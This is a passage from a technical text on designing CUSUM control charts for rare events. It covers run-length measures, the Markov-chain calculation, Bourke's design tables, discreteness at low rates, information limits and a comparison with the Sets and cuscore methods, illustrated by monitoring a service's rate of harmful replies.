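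The choice of measure makes only a moderate difference in the running example. Starting from a Bernoulli score of zero, the chart takes about 126,000 replies to detect a doubling of the event rate. That is 5,000 more than when starting from a geometric score of zero, because the Bernoulli score stays at zero until the first event. For a long-running chart in a typical state, Bourke's tables give 23 events, or 115,000 replies.

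The likelihood formula gives the best k only for the worst case. When Bourke searched for the k that minimised the delay in a long-running chart, it was larger than the likelihood value in all 90 designs he examined. The improvement in delay was 10.5% for a chart with a false alarm every 25 events and a 50% rise in the rate, but 0.5% for the design in the running example. Head starts also change the best k. For a doubling of the rate and a false alarm every 100 events, with both charts starting at half their limits, the delay was 2.3% longer with the likelihood k than with the best k.

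The likelihood formula would give Bourke's k = 7,210 for a rise to about 18.6 per 100,000 instead of 20. The running example's chart, started at zero, is therefore exactly optimal in Lorden's sense for that slightly smaller rise. The theorem doesn't guarantee this if the true baseline differs from p0, the new rate is unknown, or harmful replies arrive in clumps. It also doesn't rule out a faster chart that uses more information than a yes or no for each reply.

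## Choosing the alarm limit from run lengths

For a given reference value k, the alarm limit h determines how often false alarms occur and how long a real rise goes undetected. To choose h, the user picks a tolerable run length at the baseline rate, finds the limit that produces it, and checks whether the detection delay is acceptable. Published run lengths help only if the user knows their units and when the rise is assumed to start.

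### Trials, events and time

A Bernoulli CUSUM updates its score at every trial, so its average run length (ARL) is a number of trials. A geometric CUSUM updates only at events, so its ARL is a number of events. Some authors avoid confusion by using separate names, such as average number inspected (ANI) for trials and average time to signal (ATS) for time. At a constant event rate p, the conversions are

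- trials = events / p
- time = trials / (trials per unit of time).

The right p is the process's actual event rate. At the baseline of 10 per 100,000, 1,000 events between false alarms correspond to 10 million replies, or 100 days for a service that sends 100,000 replies a day. After the rate doubles, an event arrives every 5,000 replies on average, so a delay of 23 events corresponds to 115,000 replies, or a little over one day.

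When trials are not counted, a run length in events can be converted to hours by dividing it by the event rate per hour. Bourke gives the example of a machine that normally breaks down every 50 hours. If a chart averages 100 breakdowns between false alarms, it averages 5,000 hours between them. If the chart takes an average of 12.6 breakdowns to detect a doubled rate, when breakdowns come every 25 hours, the average delay is 315 hours.

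### Where the score stands when the rise begins

Detection delay also depends on the chart's score when the event rate rises. A zero-state run length starts from a score of zero, and a head-start run length from a higher chosen value. A steady-state run length is averaged over the scores the chart might have after running for a long time at the baseline rate.

The steady state has two definitions. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, consider only charts that have not yet given a false alarm. Bourke lets the chart reset after each false alarm and continue, which is closer to how people use charts. The choice of definition rarely matters when false alarms are far apart.

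Mousavi and Reynolds point out that measuring delay from start-up assumes the problem was present when monitoring began, although most rises come later. This assumption favours any chart with a hidden head start. For example, a chart that signals when an event arrives within 60 trials of the previous one has no previous event at start-up, so it counts from the first trial as if an event had just happened. Saccucci and colleagues calculated that this chart takes 21 trials on average to detect a rise from 1% to 5% that is present from the start, but 34 when the rise begins after the chart has been running for a long time.

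This problem affected the birth-defect literature for years. Sego and colleagues used steady-state run lengths, unlike nearly all earlier comparisons involving the Sets method. Sego's dissertation, *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, attributes misleading conclusions in many of those comparisons to unrealistic or unstated assumptions. *Dubious new control chart designs* (2021) describes the same pattern in two decades of newer charts, which perform deceptively well from start-up but poorly in steady state. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) advise being suspicious of any method supported only by its zero-state ARL. Start-up figures are still appropriate for a user who wants to know how soon a new chart would reveal an existing problem.

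### Rises that begin at an event or between events

In 1973 Lorden and Eisenberger assumed that the rate can change only when an event occurs. Each gap between events then has a single rate, which simplifies the calculation. The alternative is to assume that the rate rises at an arbitrary moment, usually partway through a gap.

Detection is slower in the second case because the gap containing the rise tends to be long. An arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, since long gaps cover more of the record. In the running example, an average of 10,000 replies have passed since the last event when the rise begins, and the next event is 5,000 replies away. The whole gap therefore averages 15,000 replies, three times the average gap at the doubled rate. Bourke derives its distribution: with event rates μ0 before the rise and μ1 after it, the probability that the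 gap is no longer than y is

1 + [μ0 e^(−μ1 y) − μ1 e^(−μ0 y)] / (μ1 − μ0).

With k = 7,210, only 26% of such gaps are short enough to raise the score, compared with 76% of gaps entirely at the doubled rate.

Bourke's tables give an average delay of 21.0 events if the doubling begins at an event and 23.0 if it begins at an arbitrary moment, a difference of 10,000 replies. For the chart that Saccucci and colleagues studied, the corresponding delays after a rise from 1% to 2.5% were 425 and 488 trials. They consider the arbitrary moment generally more realistic, and it suits a software update, whose timing doesn't depend on when harmful replies occur. The change could begin at an event if the event causes it, as when users see a harmful reply and copy the request that produced it.

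### The Markov-chain calculation

Brook and Evans showed in 1972 how to calculate a CUSUM's run lengths by treating the score as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. As a small example, suppose each event raises the score by 2, each harmless trial lowers it by 1 down to a floor of zero, and the chart signals at 3 or more, so it signals whenever two events fall within three consecutive trials. Before an alarm the score can only be 0, 1 or 2, and the table gives the probability of each move when the event rate is p.

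| Score now | Next score 0 | Next score 1 | Next score 2 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − p | 0 | p | 0 |
| 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | p |

Let L0, L1 and L2 be the average number of trials still to come before an alarm from each score. Every score uses up one trial and then leads to another score or to the alarm, so

L0 = 1 + (1 − p)L0 + pL2

L1 = 1 + (1 − p)L0

L2 = 1 + (1 − p)L1.

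At p = 0.1, the solution is L0 = 62.6, L1 = 57.4 and L2 = 52.6. At p = 0.2, it is 18.9, 16.1 and 13.9. For a chart of any size, the same equations take the form

L = (I − R)⁻¹1,

where R is the table without its alarm column, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

The steady-state delay is the average of the three delays at p = 0.2, weighted by how often the chart is at each score before the rise. If the baseline is 0.1 and the user resets the score to zero after each false alarm, then over a long period the score is 0 before 84.0% of trials, 1 before 7.6% and 2 before 8.4%. The steady-state delay is therefore 18.3 trials. If the rise begins just after an event that caused no alarm, the score must be 2 and the delay is 13.9 trials, compared with 18.9 from a score of 0.

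The user finds the alarm limit by repeating the calculation with different limits until the in-control ARL reaches its target. For the running example, the Bernoulli form of the chart has 62,198 possible scores, but a computer can still solve the equations because each row of the table has only two non-zero entries. To shorten the calculation, Bourke approximates the gaps with a continuous exponential distribution and divides the range from zero to the alarm limit into 800 steps. The R function *bernoulli_ARL* also divides the range into steps, and can account for differences in risk between patients.

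### Simulation and a formula for quick designs

Simulation is useful when the scores are hard to put in a table, for example when trials depend on one another or outcomes arrive late. When events are rare, simulating the gaps between them is much faster than simulating individual trials, since 10 million replies at the baseline rate contain only about 1,000 events. In-control run lengths have a standard deviation close to their mean, so 10,000 simulated runs give the average with a standard error of about 1%, which is enough to choose a limit. Measuring small differences between charts takes many more runs. Bourke used 25 million runs to check one of his Markov-chain results, and the two methods gave 9.3237 and 9.3240 events.

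Reynolds and Stoumbos also offered an approximation from diffusion theory, which treats the score as a continuously moving quantity and then corrects for its jumps. When events are rare and k comes from the likelihood formula, an approximation of this kind needs only a calculator. With h as the limit of the Bernoulli form, r1 and r2 as defined for that chart, and a = r2(h + 1/3), the average run lengths from a score of zero are about

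- (e^a − a − 1) / (r1 − r2·p0) trials at the baseline rate
- (e^(−a) + a − 1) / (r2·p1 − r1) trials at the elevated rate.

For 10 million replies between false alarms in the running example, a must be 5.75, which makes the limit 7.96. The second line then gives a delay of 123,000 replies. An exact calculation for this limit gives 9.99 million replies between false alarms, so the approximation is good enough for design. A different k or a steady-state delay requires the Markov chain, simulation or published tables.

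### Bourke's search and tables

Bourke searched for the k and h that minimise the steady-state delay, subject to a chosen in-control ARL for a chart that starts at half its limit. He tried 111 values of k in steps of 0.01. For each k, he found the limit h that just met the target ARL and calculated the delay after a rise. He then refined the best k in steps of 0.001. He did this for ten in-control ARLs, from 25 to 2,000 events, and nine rises, from 1.5 to 10 times the baseline.

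The table lists some of his designs for a rise that begins at an arbitrary time. It gives k and h in units of the average baseline gap, so a user with a baseline rate of 10 per 100,000 multiplies both by 10,000.

| Events between false alarms | Rise to detect | k | h | Events to detect | Replies to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 times | 0.762 | 3.598 | 12.6 | 63,000 |
| 300 | 2 times | 0.735 | 4.444 | 17.3 | 87,000 |
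| 1,000 | 1.5 times | 0.840 | 9.622 | 45.9 | 306,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 times | 0.721 | 5.499 | 23.0 | 115,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 times | 0.574 | 2.986 | 12.8 | 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 times | 0.423 | 1.562 | 8.1 | 16,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 times | 0.716 | 6.133 | 26.4 | 132,000 |

For the same doubling, making false alarms ten times rarer, from one every 100 events to one every 1,000, less than doubles the detection delay. Going from one every 1,000 to one every 2,000 adds only 17,000 replies to the delay. This is because the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. Small rises take much longer to detect, with a 50% rise taking over two and a half times as many replies as a doubling.

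Tuning k matters much less than setting h correctly. Tuning improved on the likelihood formula by 1% or less in 73 of the 90 designs, by more than 2% in only five, and by at most 10.5%. The tuned k is larger, which makes the chart a little more sensitive to small rises and less sensitive to large ones. For a chart that Bourke designed to detect a 50% rise with 100 events between false alarms, the tuned version detected a 25% rise almost 7% faster but had no advantage for rises above about 63%.

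The choice of constants hardly depends on whether the rise begins at an event or at an arbitrary moment. Bourke's search gave the same k and h for both in 66 of the 90 cases. His earlier paper, *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart*, gives similar tables for counted gaps and a way to extrapolate them to a baseline of 10 per 100,000. Those tables stop at 300 events between false alarms, so the newer ones suit the running example better.

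### How widely run lengths vary

An average of 10 million replies between false alarms does not mean that the first will come after about 10 million. Once any head start has worn off, an in-control chart has nearly the same small chance of signalling in each new stretch of trials. Its run lengths therefore follow something close to an exponential distribution, with many short runs and a few very long ones. The chance of at least one false alarm within N trials is about

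1 − e^(−N/ARL),

with the ARL also in trials. For the running example this gives 26% within 3 million replies, 63% within 10 million and 97% within 36.5 million, a year's traffic at 100,000 a day. Starting at half the limit raises the first figure to about 29%, because it makes early false alarms more likely.

Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, uses the median run length because the distribution is so skewed. He simulated a chart with a limit of 2 that subtracts 0.02 for each part tested. At a defect rate of 1%, the mean run length was 1,379 parts, but the median was 960. Five per cent of runs ended within 114 parts, and another five per cent lasted beyond 4,048.

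For a programme of fixed length, Crowder suggests a median run length longer than the whole programme. This standard is lenient because it allows almost a 50% chance of a false alarm before the programme ends. In his illustration of 20 parts tested once a year for 20 years, the median was about 390 parts, and the simulated record had a false alarm at part 334.

A stricter user can solve the formula for the ARL. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 10% over a year's 36.5 million replies requires an ARL of about 346 million replies, or 34,600 events. Bourke's tables stop far short of this, but extending their pattern suggests a delay of roughly 40 events, or 200,000 replies, after the event rate doubles. That would be less than twice the delay under the looser limit.

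Detection delays vary too. From a score of zero, the running example's chart takes 126,000 replies on average to detect a doubling, with a standard deviation of about 71,000. The spread was even wider in Crowder's results for a production chart, where the middle 90% of delays ran from 172 to 3,500 parts when the defect rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%. Crowder had chosen the chart's settings to detect twofold and fourfold rises quickly, but at 1% its score still tended to fall slightly, so each alarm depended on a chance cluster of defects.

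### Criticism of the average run length

In *Rethinking Control Chart Design and Evaluation* (2019), Woodall and Faltin criticise how researchers use the ARL to compare charts. The usual comparison assumes that every departure from the baseline, however small, should be detected as quickly as possible. With enough data, a chart designed this way will raise alarms about changes that nobody needs to act on. Woodall and Faltin instead propose three regions: acceptable rates, unacceptable rates, and a range between them where the user does not mind whether the chart signals.

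*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* turns this proposal into a design method for normally distributed measurements. The user sets the in-control ARL at the worst acceptable level and tunes the chart to detect the nearest unacceptable one. The same approach works for rare events. Suppose that up to 12 harmful replies per 100,000 are acceptable and 20 are not. The running example's chart would signal about every 1.7 million replies at a steady rate of 12. A chart built to detect a rise from 12 to 20, with 1,000 events between false alarms at 12, would signal about every 8.3 million replies at a rate of 12 and every 89 million at a rate of 10. It would respond more slowly to a real problem, taking about 185,000 replies to detect a rise to 20, compared with 126,000 for the running example's chart.

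The ARL is also less suitable when monitoring continues after an alarm, as it usually does in hospitals and online services. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that it makes most sense for a process that stops at each signal, as a production line might. For continued monitoring, they suggest supplementing the ARL with the conditional expected delay, the average wait for an alarm among charts that had not already signalled when the rise began. They also suggest the detection percentage and the recall rate, which describe how often a chart catches real changes. These measures can include a deadline, which is often what the user cares about. In the running example, the chart detects a doubling within 260,000 replies roughly 95% of the time.

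## Checking discreteness and detection delay at very low rates

In Bourke's tables, the gap between events can have any length, as a time can. Trials come in whole numbers, so the tables are only approximate for a chart that counts trials. The approximation is rough at event rates of 1% or 2% and almost perfect at 10 per 100,000. As events become rarer, however, a chart needs more and more trials to detect a rise in their rate.

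### A score that moves in steps

In the Bernoulli chart, every trial subtracts 1/m from the score and an event also adds 1, so the score is always a multiple of 1/m. Moving the alarm limit within the gap between two neighbouring multiples does not change any alarm. When the limit crosses a multiple, the in-control ARL jumps, and no limit can achieve a target ARL between the values before and after the jump.

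Ross and colleagues ran into this problem when they set up CUSUMs for comparison with their own test. They wanted the smallest possible in-control ARL above 500 trials, and usually got between 500 and 600. For the chart designed to detect a rise from 10% to 90%, no limit gave an ARL between 400 and 800. In that chart, an event raises the score by one half and a trial without one lowers it by the same amount. A direct calculation gives in-control ARLs of 10, 110, 1,020 and 9,220 trials for limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with no values possible in between.

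The size of the jumps follows from the likelihood scores. One step of the limit is worth ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)) on the log-likelihood scale, and the in-control ARL grows roughly exponentially with the limit on that scale. Each step therefore multiplies the ARL by about

(1 − p0) / (1 − p1).

The factor is 9 for a rise from 10% to 90% but only 1.015 for a rise from 1% to 2.5%, so in the second case a user can get within 1% of any target. Exact results from Saccucci and colleagues agree with the formula at a lower rate. For a chart with a baseline of 30 events per 100,000 and an elevated rate of 180, raising the limit by 66 steps lengthened the ARL from 30,001 trials to 33,354, or about 0.16% per step. In the running example, one step changes the ARL by about 0.01%.

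### Rounding the published constants

Users of Bourke's tables face a related problem, because they multiply k and h by the average gap and then round both to whole numbers. Bourke checked the effect of this rounding for baseline rates from 2% down to 0.2%, using a version of the chart that counts only the harmless trials between events, which average 1/p0 − 1, and rounding k down. The table shows results for a chart designed to detect a tripling of the rate with 200 events between false alarms.

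| Baseline rate | k before rounding | k used | h used | Events between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28.96 | 28 | 111 | 238 |
| 1% | 58.51 | 58 | 225 | 204 |
| 0.9% | 65.08 | 65 | 250 | 191 |
| 0.7% | 83.84 | 83 | 322 | 210 |
| 0.5% | 117.61 | 117 | 452 | 204 |
| 0.4% | 147.16 | 147 | 566 | 198 |
| 0.2% | 294.91 | 294 | 1,133 | 203 |

Bourke suggests that rounding probably caused the uneven results, and the ARLs support this. The ARL is too long where rounding removed most of a unit from k, as at 2% and 0.7%, and slightly too short where it removed almost nothing, as at 0.9% and 0.4%. A lower k makes each event count for less, so false alarms become rarer. Removing 0.96 from a k of 29 has a much larger effect than removing 0.91 from a k of 295 because it is a larger fraction of k.

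The other two charts in the check, with targets of 100 and 300 events, showed the same pattern. At 0.5% and below, all three came within about 2% of their targets. Bourke therefore recommends the tables as approximate guidance for baseline rates up to about 0.5%. This cutoff is not sharp. At a baseline of 1%, Saccucci and colleagues' chart for a 2.5-fold rise detects it in 12.2 events, with about 290 events between false alarms. Bourke's table gives 12.5 events for a target of 300. Above 0.5%, a user can still start from the tables, calculate the ARL for the rounded constants, and adjust the chart's limit by a few trials if the ARL misses the target.

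### Why the baseline rate drops out

At the running example's baseline, which is one-fiftieth of Bourke's 0.5%, rounding is no longer a concern. At such low rates, the chart's run length, measured in events, hardly depends on the baseline rate.

The probability that a gap exceeds n trials is (1 − p0)^n, since all n trials must be harmless. Let y be the length of a gap in units of the average baseline gap, 1/p0. The probability that a gap exceeds y is then

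(1 − p0)^(y/p0),

which approaches e^(−y) as p0 falls towards zero. This is the exponential distribution with mean 1, and it does not contain p0. If the rate rises to c times the baseline, the same argument gives e^(−cy), which depends only on the size of the rise. The convergence is quick. The probability that a gap exceeds the average is 36.79% in the limit, 36.70% at a baseline of 0.5%, and 36.42% at 2%.

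Measuring the score, k, h and the gaps in units of 1/p0 does not change when a chart signals. If two charts have different baselines but the same k and h in these units, their gaps have almost the same distribution and the same rule applies to them. The charts therefore need almost the same number of events on average to signal. Bourke relies on this property when setting the baseline rate to 1 throughout the tables.

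The baseline rate, p0, matters again when the user converts events into trials. A chart that needs E events to detect a rise to c times the baseline needs E/(c × p0) trials. With 1,000 events between false alarms, Bourke's delay is 23.0 events for a doubling of the baseline rate and 5.5 for a tenfold rise, each on a chart tuned for that rise.

| Baseline rate | Average trials between false alarms | Average trials to detect a doubling | Average trials to detect a tenfold rise | Time to detect a doubling at 100,000 trials a day |
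|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 11,500 | 550 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 115,000 | 5,500 | 1.2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1.15 million | 55,000 | 11.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 11.5 million | 550,000 | 115 days |

With a baseline rate of one harmful reply in a million, the chart would take almost four months to detect a doubling at a service with 100,000 replies a day, and a little over a day at a service with ten million. In every row, 23 harmful replies occur before the alarm, about half of which would have occurred without the rise. A rarer type of event therefore takes longer to detect but does no more damage before the alarm, if each event is equally serious.

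The last row also allows only one false alarm per billion replies, or one in 27 years at 100,000 replies a day. Few operators need false alarms to be that rare. If an operator instead allows one per 10 million replies, the interval at a baseline of 1 in 100,000 is 100 events, and Bourke's delay for a doubling falls from 23.0 events to 12.6, or 630,000 replies. At a baseline of one in a million, even the loosest design in the tables, with 25 events between false alarms, takes 7.5 events, or 3.75 million replies, to detect a doubling. That is a third of the delay in the last row, but still more than a month of traffic.

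### Information per trial

A cleverer chart could not remove this delay, because each trial contains too little information. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which one trial raises the log-likelihood ratio once the rate has risen. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, gives it for yes/no outcomes as

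D = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

With p1 = c × p0 and a small p0, this is close to

D ≈ p0 (c ln c − c + 1).

The information per trial, D, is thus proportional to the baseline rate. When the rate doubles from 10 per 100,000, D is 0.0000386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). When it doubles from one in a million, D is a hundredth as large, so a chart needs a hundred times as many trials to accumulate the same evidence.

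The size of the rise also matters. The next table gives the information per 1/p0 trials and the delay in multiples of 1/p0 trials, where 1/p0 is the average gap between events at the baseline rate. The delays come from Bourke's designs with 1,000 events between false alarms.

| Rise | Information per 1/p0 trials, in nats | Average delay, in units of 1/p0 trials | Evidence gathered by the alarm, in nats |
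|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.108 | 30.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 times | 0.386 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 times | 1.296 | 4.27 | 5.5 |
| 5 times | 4.047 | 1.62 | 6.6 |
| 10 times | 14.03 | 0.55 | 7.7 |

The information rate varies 130-fold between the first row and the last, but the evidence accumulated by the alarm varies only from 3.3 to 7.7 nats, so most of the difference in delay comes from how quickly evidence accumulates.

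These figures describe only CUSUMs, but Moustakides' theorem rules out any faster chart, at least for the worst-case delay, which grows as 1/p0 when the false-alarm interval is fixed in events. The result also holds in the limit where trials merge into continuous time and events form a Poisson process. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016) proved this in *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* for a broad family of processes that includes the Poisson process. They first allowed the change to happen only at points on a regular grid, where Moustakides' method works, and then made the grid progressively finer. Recording the exact time of every event would therefore not prevent this growth in delay.

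A simpler argument also applies to average delays. Harmless trials are evidence against a rise, so a sensible rule signals only when an event occurs. After a rise to p1, the first event takes 1/p1 trials on average. Even a rule that signalled at the next event would therefore take an average of 5,000 replies to detect a doubling in the running example, and 500,000 if the baseline rate were one in a million. It would also raise a false alarm at every baseline event.

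A well-known formula for detection delay is misleading at these rates. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden's first CUSUM results, in 1971, rest on an alarm threshold of ln γ, where γ is the average number of trials between false alarms, and a matching lower bound on the delay of any rule. For large γ, that bound is about ln γ / D. With γ at 10 million, ln γ is 16.1 and the formula gives 417,000 replies, more than three times the 126,000 that the running example's chart needs from a score of zero. The two figures are consistent because the bound is exact only as γ grows without limit while p0 stays fixed. Of the 16.1, 9.2 is the logarithm of the 10,000 replies per event, and the chart does not need evidence to offset that part. It is better to calculate the delay for the actual chart.

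Butt applied the same idea of limited information to fraud on Bitcoin-OTC, a site where traders rate one another. Half of the traders have no more than about two ratings. With two yes/no ratings per trader, Butt calculated that no detector relying on their count could achieve an F1 score above 0.451 against fraudsters who behave honestly much of the time. F1 combines the share of fraudsters caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and its maximum is 1. A Bernoulli CUSUM reached 95% of the ceiling for traders with so few ratings, leaving little room for improvement. Butt's result concerns classifying traders from a fixed amount of data rather than detection delay, but limited information constrains both.

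An operator who needs faster detection must therefore watch more trials or learn more from each one. A severity score can provide more information, but it helps only if the chart's model fits the scores. On Bitcoin-OTC, reducing each rating to positive or not positive lost 14% of the information about the fraudsters. A CUSUM designed for normally distributed ratings still did worse than the yes/no CUSUM, because 56% of the ratings had the same value, which a normal distribution cannot represent.

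### Gaps that are not exponential

The exponential limit depends on independent trials at a constant baseline rate. If either condition fails, the gaps can be more uneven than an exponential distribution allows, however rare the events are. Bourke measured the damage with the Weibull distribution, in which the probability that a gap exceeds x is

exp(−(λx)^β).

The shape parameter β controls how regular the gaps are, and λ sets their average length. A shape of 1 gives the exponential distribution. Below 1, many gaps are very short and a few are very long, as when events come in bursts. Above 1, events are more evenly spaced. With a shape of 0.6, 27% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 10% for exponential gaps.

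The table shows Bourke's results for two charts designed to detect a doubling, one with a target of 100 events between false alarms and one with a target of 300.

| Weibull shape | Events between false alarms, target 100 | Events between false alarms, target 300 | Events to detect a doubling, target 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 35 | 13.6 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 98 | 15.8 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 170 | 16.6 |
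| 1 (exponential) | 100 | 300 | 17.3 |
| 1.2 | 241 | 1,025 | 18.3 |
| 1.4 | 621 | 3,933 | 18.9 |

At a baseline of 10 events per 100,000 replies and 100,000 replies a day, a false alarm every 35 events instead of every 300 means one every three and a half days instead of every month. Bursts make the otherwise unusual runs of short gaps that trigger false alarms much more common, but they barely change the detection delay, because most gaps are already short after a real rise.

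Stricter designs fall further short of their targets. With a shape of 0.6, a design with a target of 100 reaches only a fifth of it, and one with a target of 300 reaches less than an eighth. If the pattern continues, the running example would reach roughly 70 events instead of its target of 1,000. Bourke advises against using the tables when the shape is below 1. Shapes above 1 make false alarms rarer than planned, which is harmless, although the user could then lower the limit to detect rises sooner.

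A mild departure from exponential gaps is hard to detect in advance. Exponential gaps have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so a user can check whether the ratio of the two is close to 1. With 100 baseline gaps, this ratio has a standard error of about 0.1. A shape parameter of 0.6 gives a ratio of about 1.76, which is easy to see. A shape parameter of 0.9 gives a ratio of about 1.11, only one standard error from the exponential value, yet it shortens the run between false alarms from the target of 300 events to 170. A user with 100 baseline events therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate almost twice the intended one. At a baseline rate of one in a million, collecting 100 events takes about 100 million replies.

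Bursts also make the ARL a poorer summary. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) accepts the ARL as a measure of false alarms when observations are independent and identically distributed, but says it may not be a valid measure otherwise. If harmful requests arrive in waves, a chart might give no signals for two months and then three in a day, and the average interval between signals would not describe either period.

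A chart can allow for predictable variation in the event rate. Suppose 5 in 100,000 replies are harmful during the day and 15 in 100,000 in the evening, because different people use the service. On a chart that assumes 10 throughout, every evening would look like a 50% rise. To correct for this, the user can measure each gap between events by the number of events expected during it, adding 0.00005 for each daytime reply and 0.00015 for each evening reply. Gaps on this scale are again close to exponential with a mean of 1, so the user can apply Bourke's k = 0.721 and h = 5.499 directly.

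*Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) shows that a CUSUM can handle similar cycles in call-centre counts, and describes the method as fairly universal and robust for users who understand its limits. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson cite a proof that, when delay is counted in events, the CUSUM remains optimal even if the baseline rate varies, provided the change multiplies that rate by a constant factor. The adjustment works only for variation that the user can measure or predict.

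### The discreteness that remains in counts

A lower event rate makes the steps in the score finer only if the chart records the number of trials between events. If the user counts events in fixed windows, such as days, the counts are still whole numbers. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the rate adds each window's count to the score and subtracts a reference value of about 1.44 times the average baseline count. If the user rounds that value to a whole number, the score can only move by whole events. Raising the limit by one event then roughly doubles the time between false alarms, whereas raising it by one reply in the running example's gap chart changes that time by about 0.01%.

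A non-integer reference value gives smaller steps. With an average of one event per window and a reference value of 1.5, the score moves in half events, and each half event added to the limit lengthens the time between false alarms by nearly 50% on average. If events become ten times rarer and the windows ten times longer, the average count stays at one and the jumps stay the same size. The chart can signal only at the end of a window, and this delay matters when choosing the window's length.

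## Choosing between the Sets method and the Bernoulli CUSUM

The Sets method is much coarser than a chart of whole-number counts because it records each gap between events only as short or long. Chen's 1978 rule signals when n consecutive gaps are each no longer than a cutoff T. The user sets n and T, then keeps a tally of consecutive short gaps instead of a running score. A long gap resets the tally to zero.

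Chen designed the Sets method for birth-defect registries. Arnkelsdóttir (1995), in *Surveillance of Rare Events. On Evaluation of the Sets Method*, explains that these registries spread after the thalidomide episode of the early 1960s, to detect another catastrophe as soon as possible. Woodall reports that Chen's method is a special case of the older runs rules that Page proposed in 1955, a year after the CUSUM.

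### How long the method runs before it signals

Let G be the probability that a gap is no longer than T. If each trial has event probability p, then G = 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is close to 1 − e^(−pT) when events are rare.

Let E(n) be the average number of events until n short gaps occur in a row. The tally must first reach n − 1, which takes E(n − 1) events on average, and then one more gap follows. That gap is short with probability G, and the run is complete. Otherwise the tally returns to zero and the whole wait begins again. So

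E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − G) × E(n),

which rearranges to E(n) = (E(n − 1) + 1)/G. Since E(0) is zero, repeated substitution gives 1/G + 1/G² + … + 1/Gⁿ, and this sum equals

(1 − Gⁿ) / (Gⁿ(1 − G)).

With n = 15 and T = 11,400 replies in the running example, 68.0% of gaps are short at the baseline rate of 10 harmful replies per 100,000, and the formula gives about 1,010 events between false alarms. If the rate doubles, 89.8% of gaps are short, and the formula gives about 40 events until an alarm.

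*Poisson Approximation to a Negative Binomial Process* (Gallus, Radaelli and Marchi, 1991) describes the usual way of choosing the settings, which is to minimise the expected delay for a given rise while limiting the rate of false alarms. In the running example, n = 15 is close to the best choice. If the user adjusts T for each n to keep about 1,000 events between false alarms, the delay is 86 events with n = 5, 46 with n = 10, and 39 or 40 for any n from 15 to 20.

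The Sets method needs roughly 65% more events than the CUSUM to detect a doubling of the rate, whether the doubling is present from the start of monitoring or begins later. When it is present from the start and both charts begin at zero, the Sets method takes 40 events and the CUSUM about 24. When it begins later, the steady-state figures are 38.5 events for the Sets method and 23 for the CUSUM, the latter published by Bourke. The Sets method's delay is only slightly shorter in the second case because, although its tally is usually above zero by then (about two on average), the gap between events in which the rate changes tends to be long and often resets the tally to zero.

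### What one long gap does

After the rate doubles, about one gap in ten is still longer than 11,400 replies, so the chance that the next 15 gaps are all short is only 20%. Otherwise, at least one long gap cancels the tally. A gap of 11,500 replies cancels it whether it follows one short gap or fourteen. On the running example's CUSUM, the same gap would lower the score by 4,290, less than a tenth of the alarm limit, and the evidence from the earlier gaps would remain.

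The Sets method also counts all short gaps equally, however short they are, so its alarms are only loosely related to the event rate. If fourteen gaps of 1,000 replies precede one of 12,000, the rate in the first 14,000 replies is ten times the baseline. The CUSUM signals at the ninth gap, but the Sets method gives no alarm and its tally returns to zero. If 15 gaps in a row are exactly 11,000 replies long, the Sets method signals even though the event rate over that stretch is 9.1 per 100,000, which is below the baseline. The CUSUM's score stays at zero throughout. This second record is unlikely in practice because real gaps vary too much.

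The tally is also at a disadvantage after a large rise, because it needs at least 15 events to get from zero to 15, however quickly they occur. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate and a starting score of zero signals a tenfold rise after about nine events.

### Two modifications

Wolter (1987) and Radaelli (1992) addressed the reset to zero with cuscore methods, which score each short gap +1 and each long gap −1 and add up the scores in a cumulative-sum chart. A long gap then lowers the total by one point instead of erasing it. *Using the Cuscore technique in the surveillance of rare health events* (1992) reports that the technique was more efficient than both the Sets method and a Shewhart chart in several examples with matched false-alarm rates.

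A calculation for the running example is consistent with this and measures the remaining loss. With a floor at zero, a cutoff of 4,970 replies and an alarm at 10 points, the cuscore also runs for about 1,000 events between false alarms. The cutoff is much lower than in the Sets method because a single long gap sets the cuscore back less.

| Method | Settings, in replies where they are lengths | Events to detect a doubling present from the start | Events to detect a doubling that begins later | Replies to detect a doubling that begins later |
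|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 15 gaps of at most 11,400 | 40 | 38.5 | 193,000 |
| Cuscore | cutoff 4,970, alarm at 10 points | 33 | 31.2 | 156,000 |
| CUSUM | k = 7,210, h = 54,989 | 24 | 23.0 | 115,000 |

In the first delay column, the Sets method, the cuscore and the CUSUM all start from zero. The cuscore scores a long gap as −1, which removes a little under half of the difference between the Sets method and the CUSUM. Most of the remaining difference arises because the cuscore still treats a gap of 10 replies like one of 4,900.

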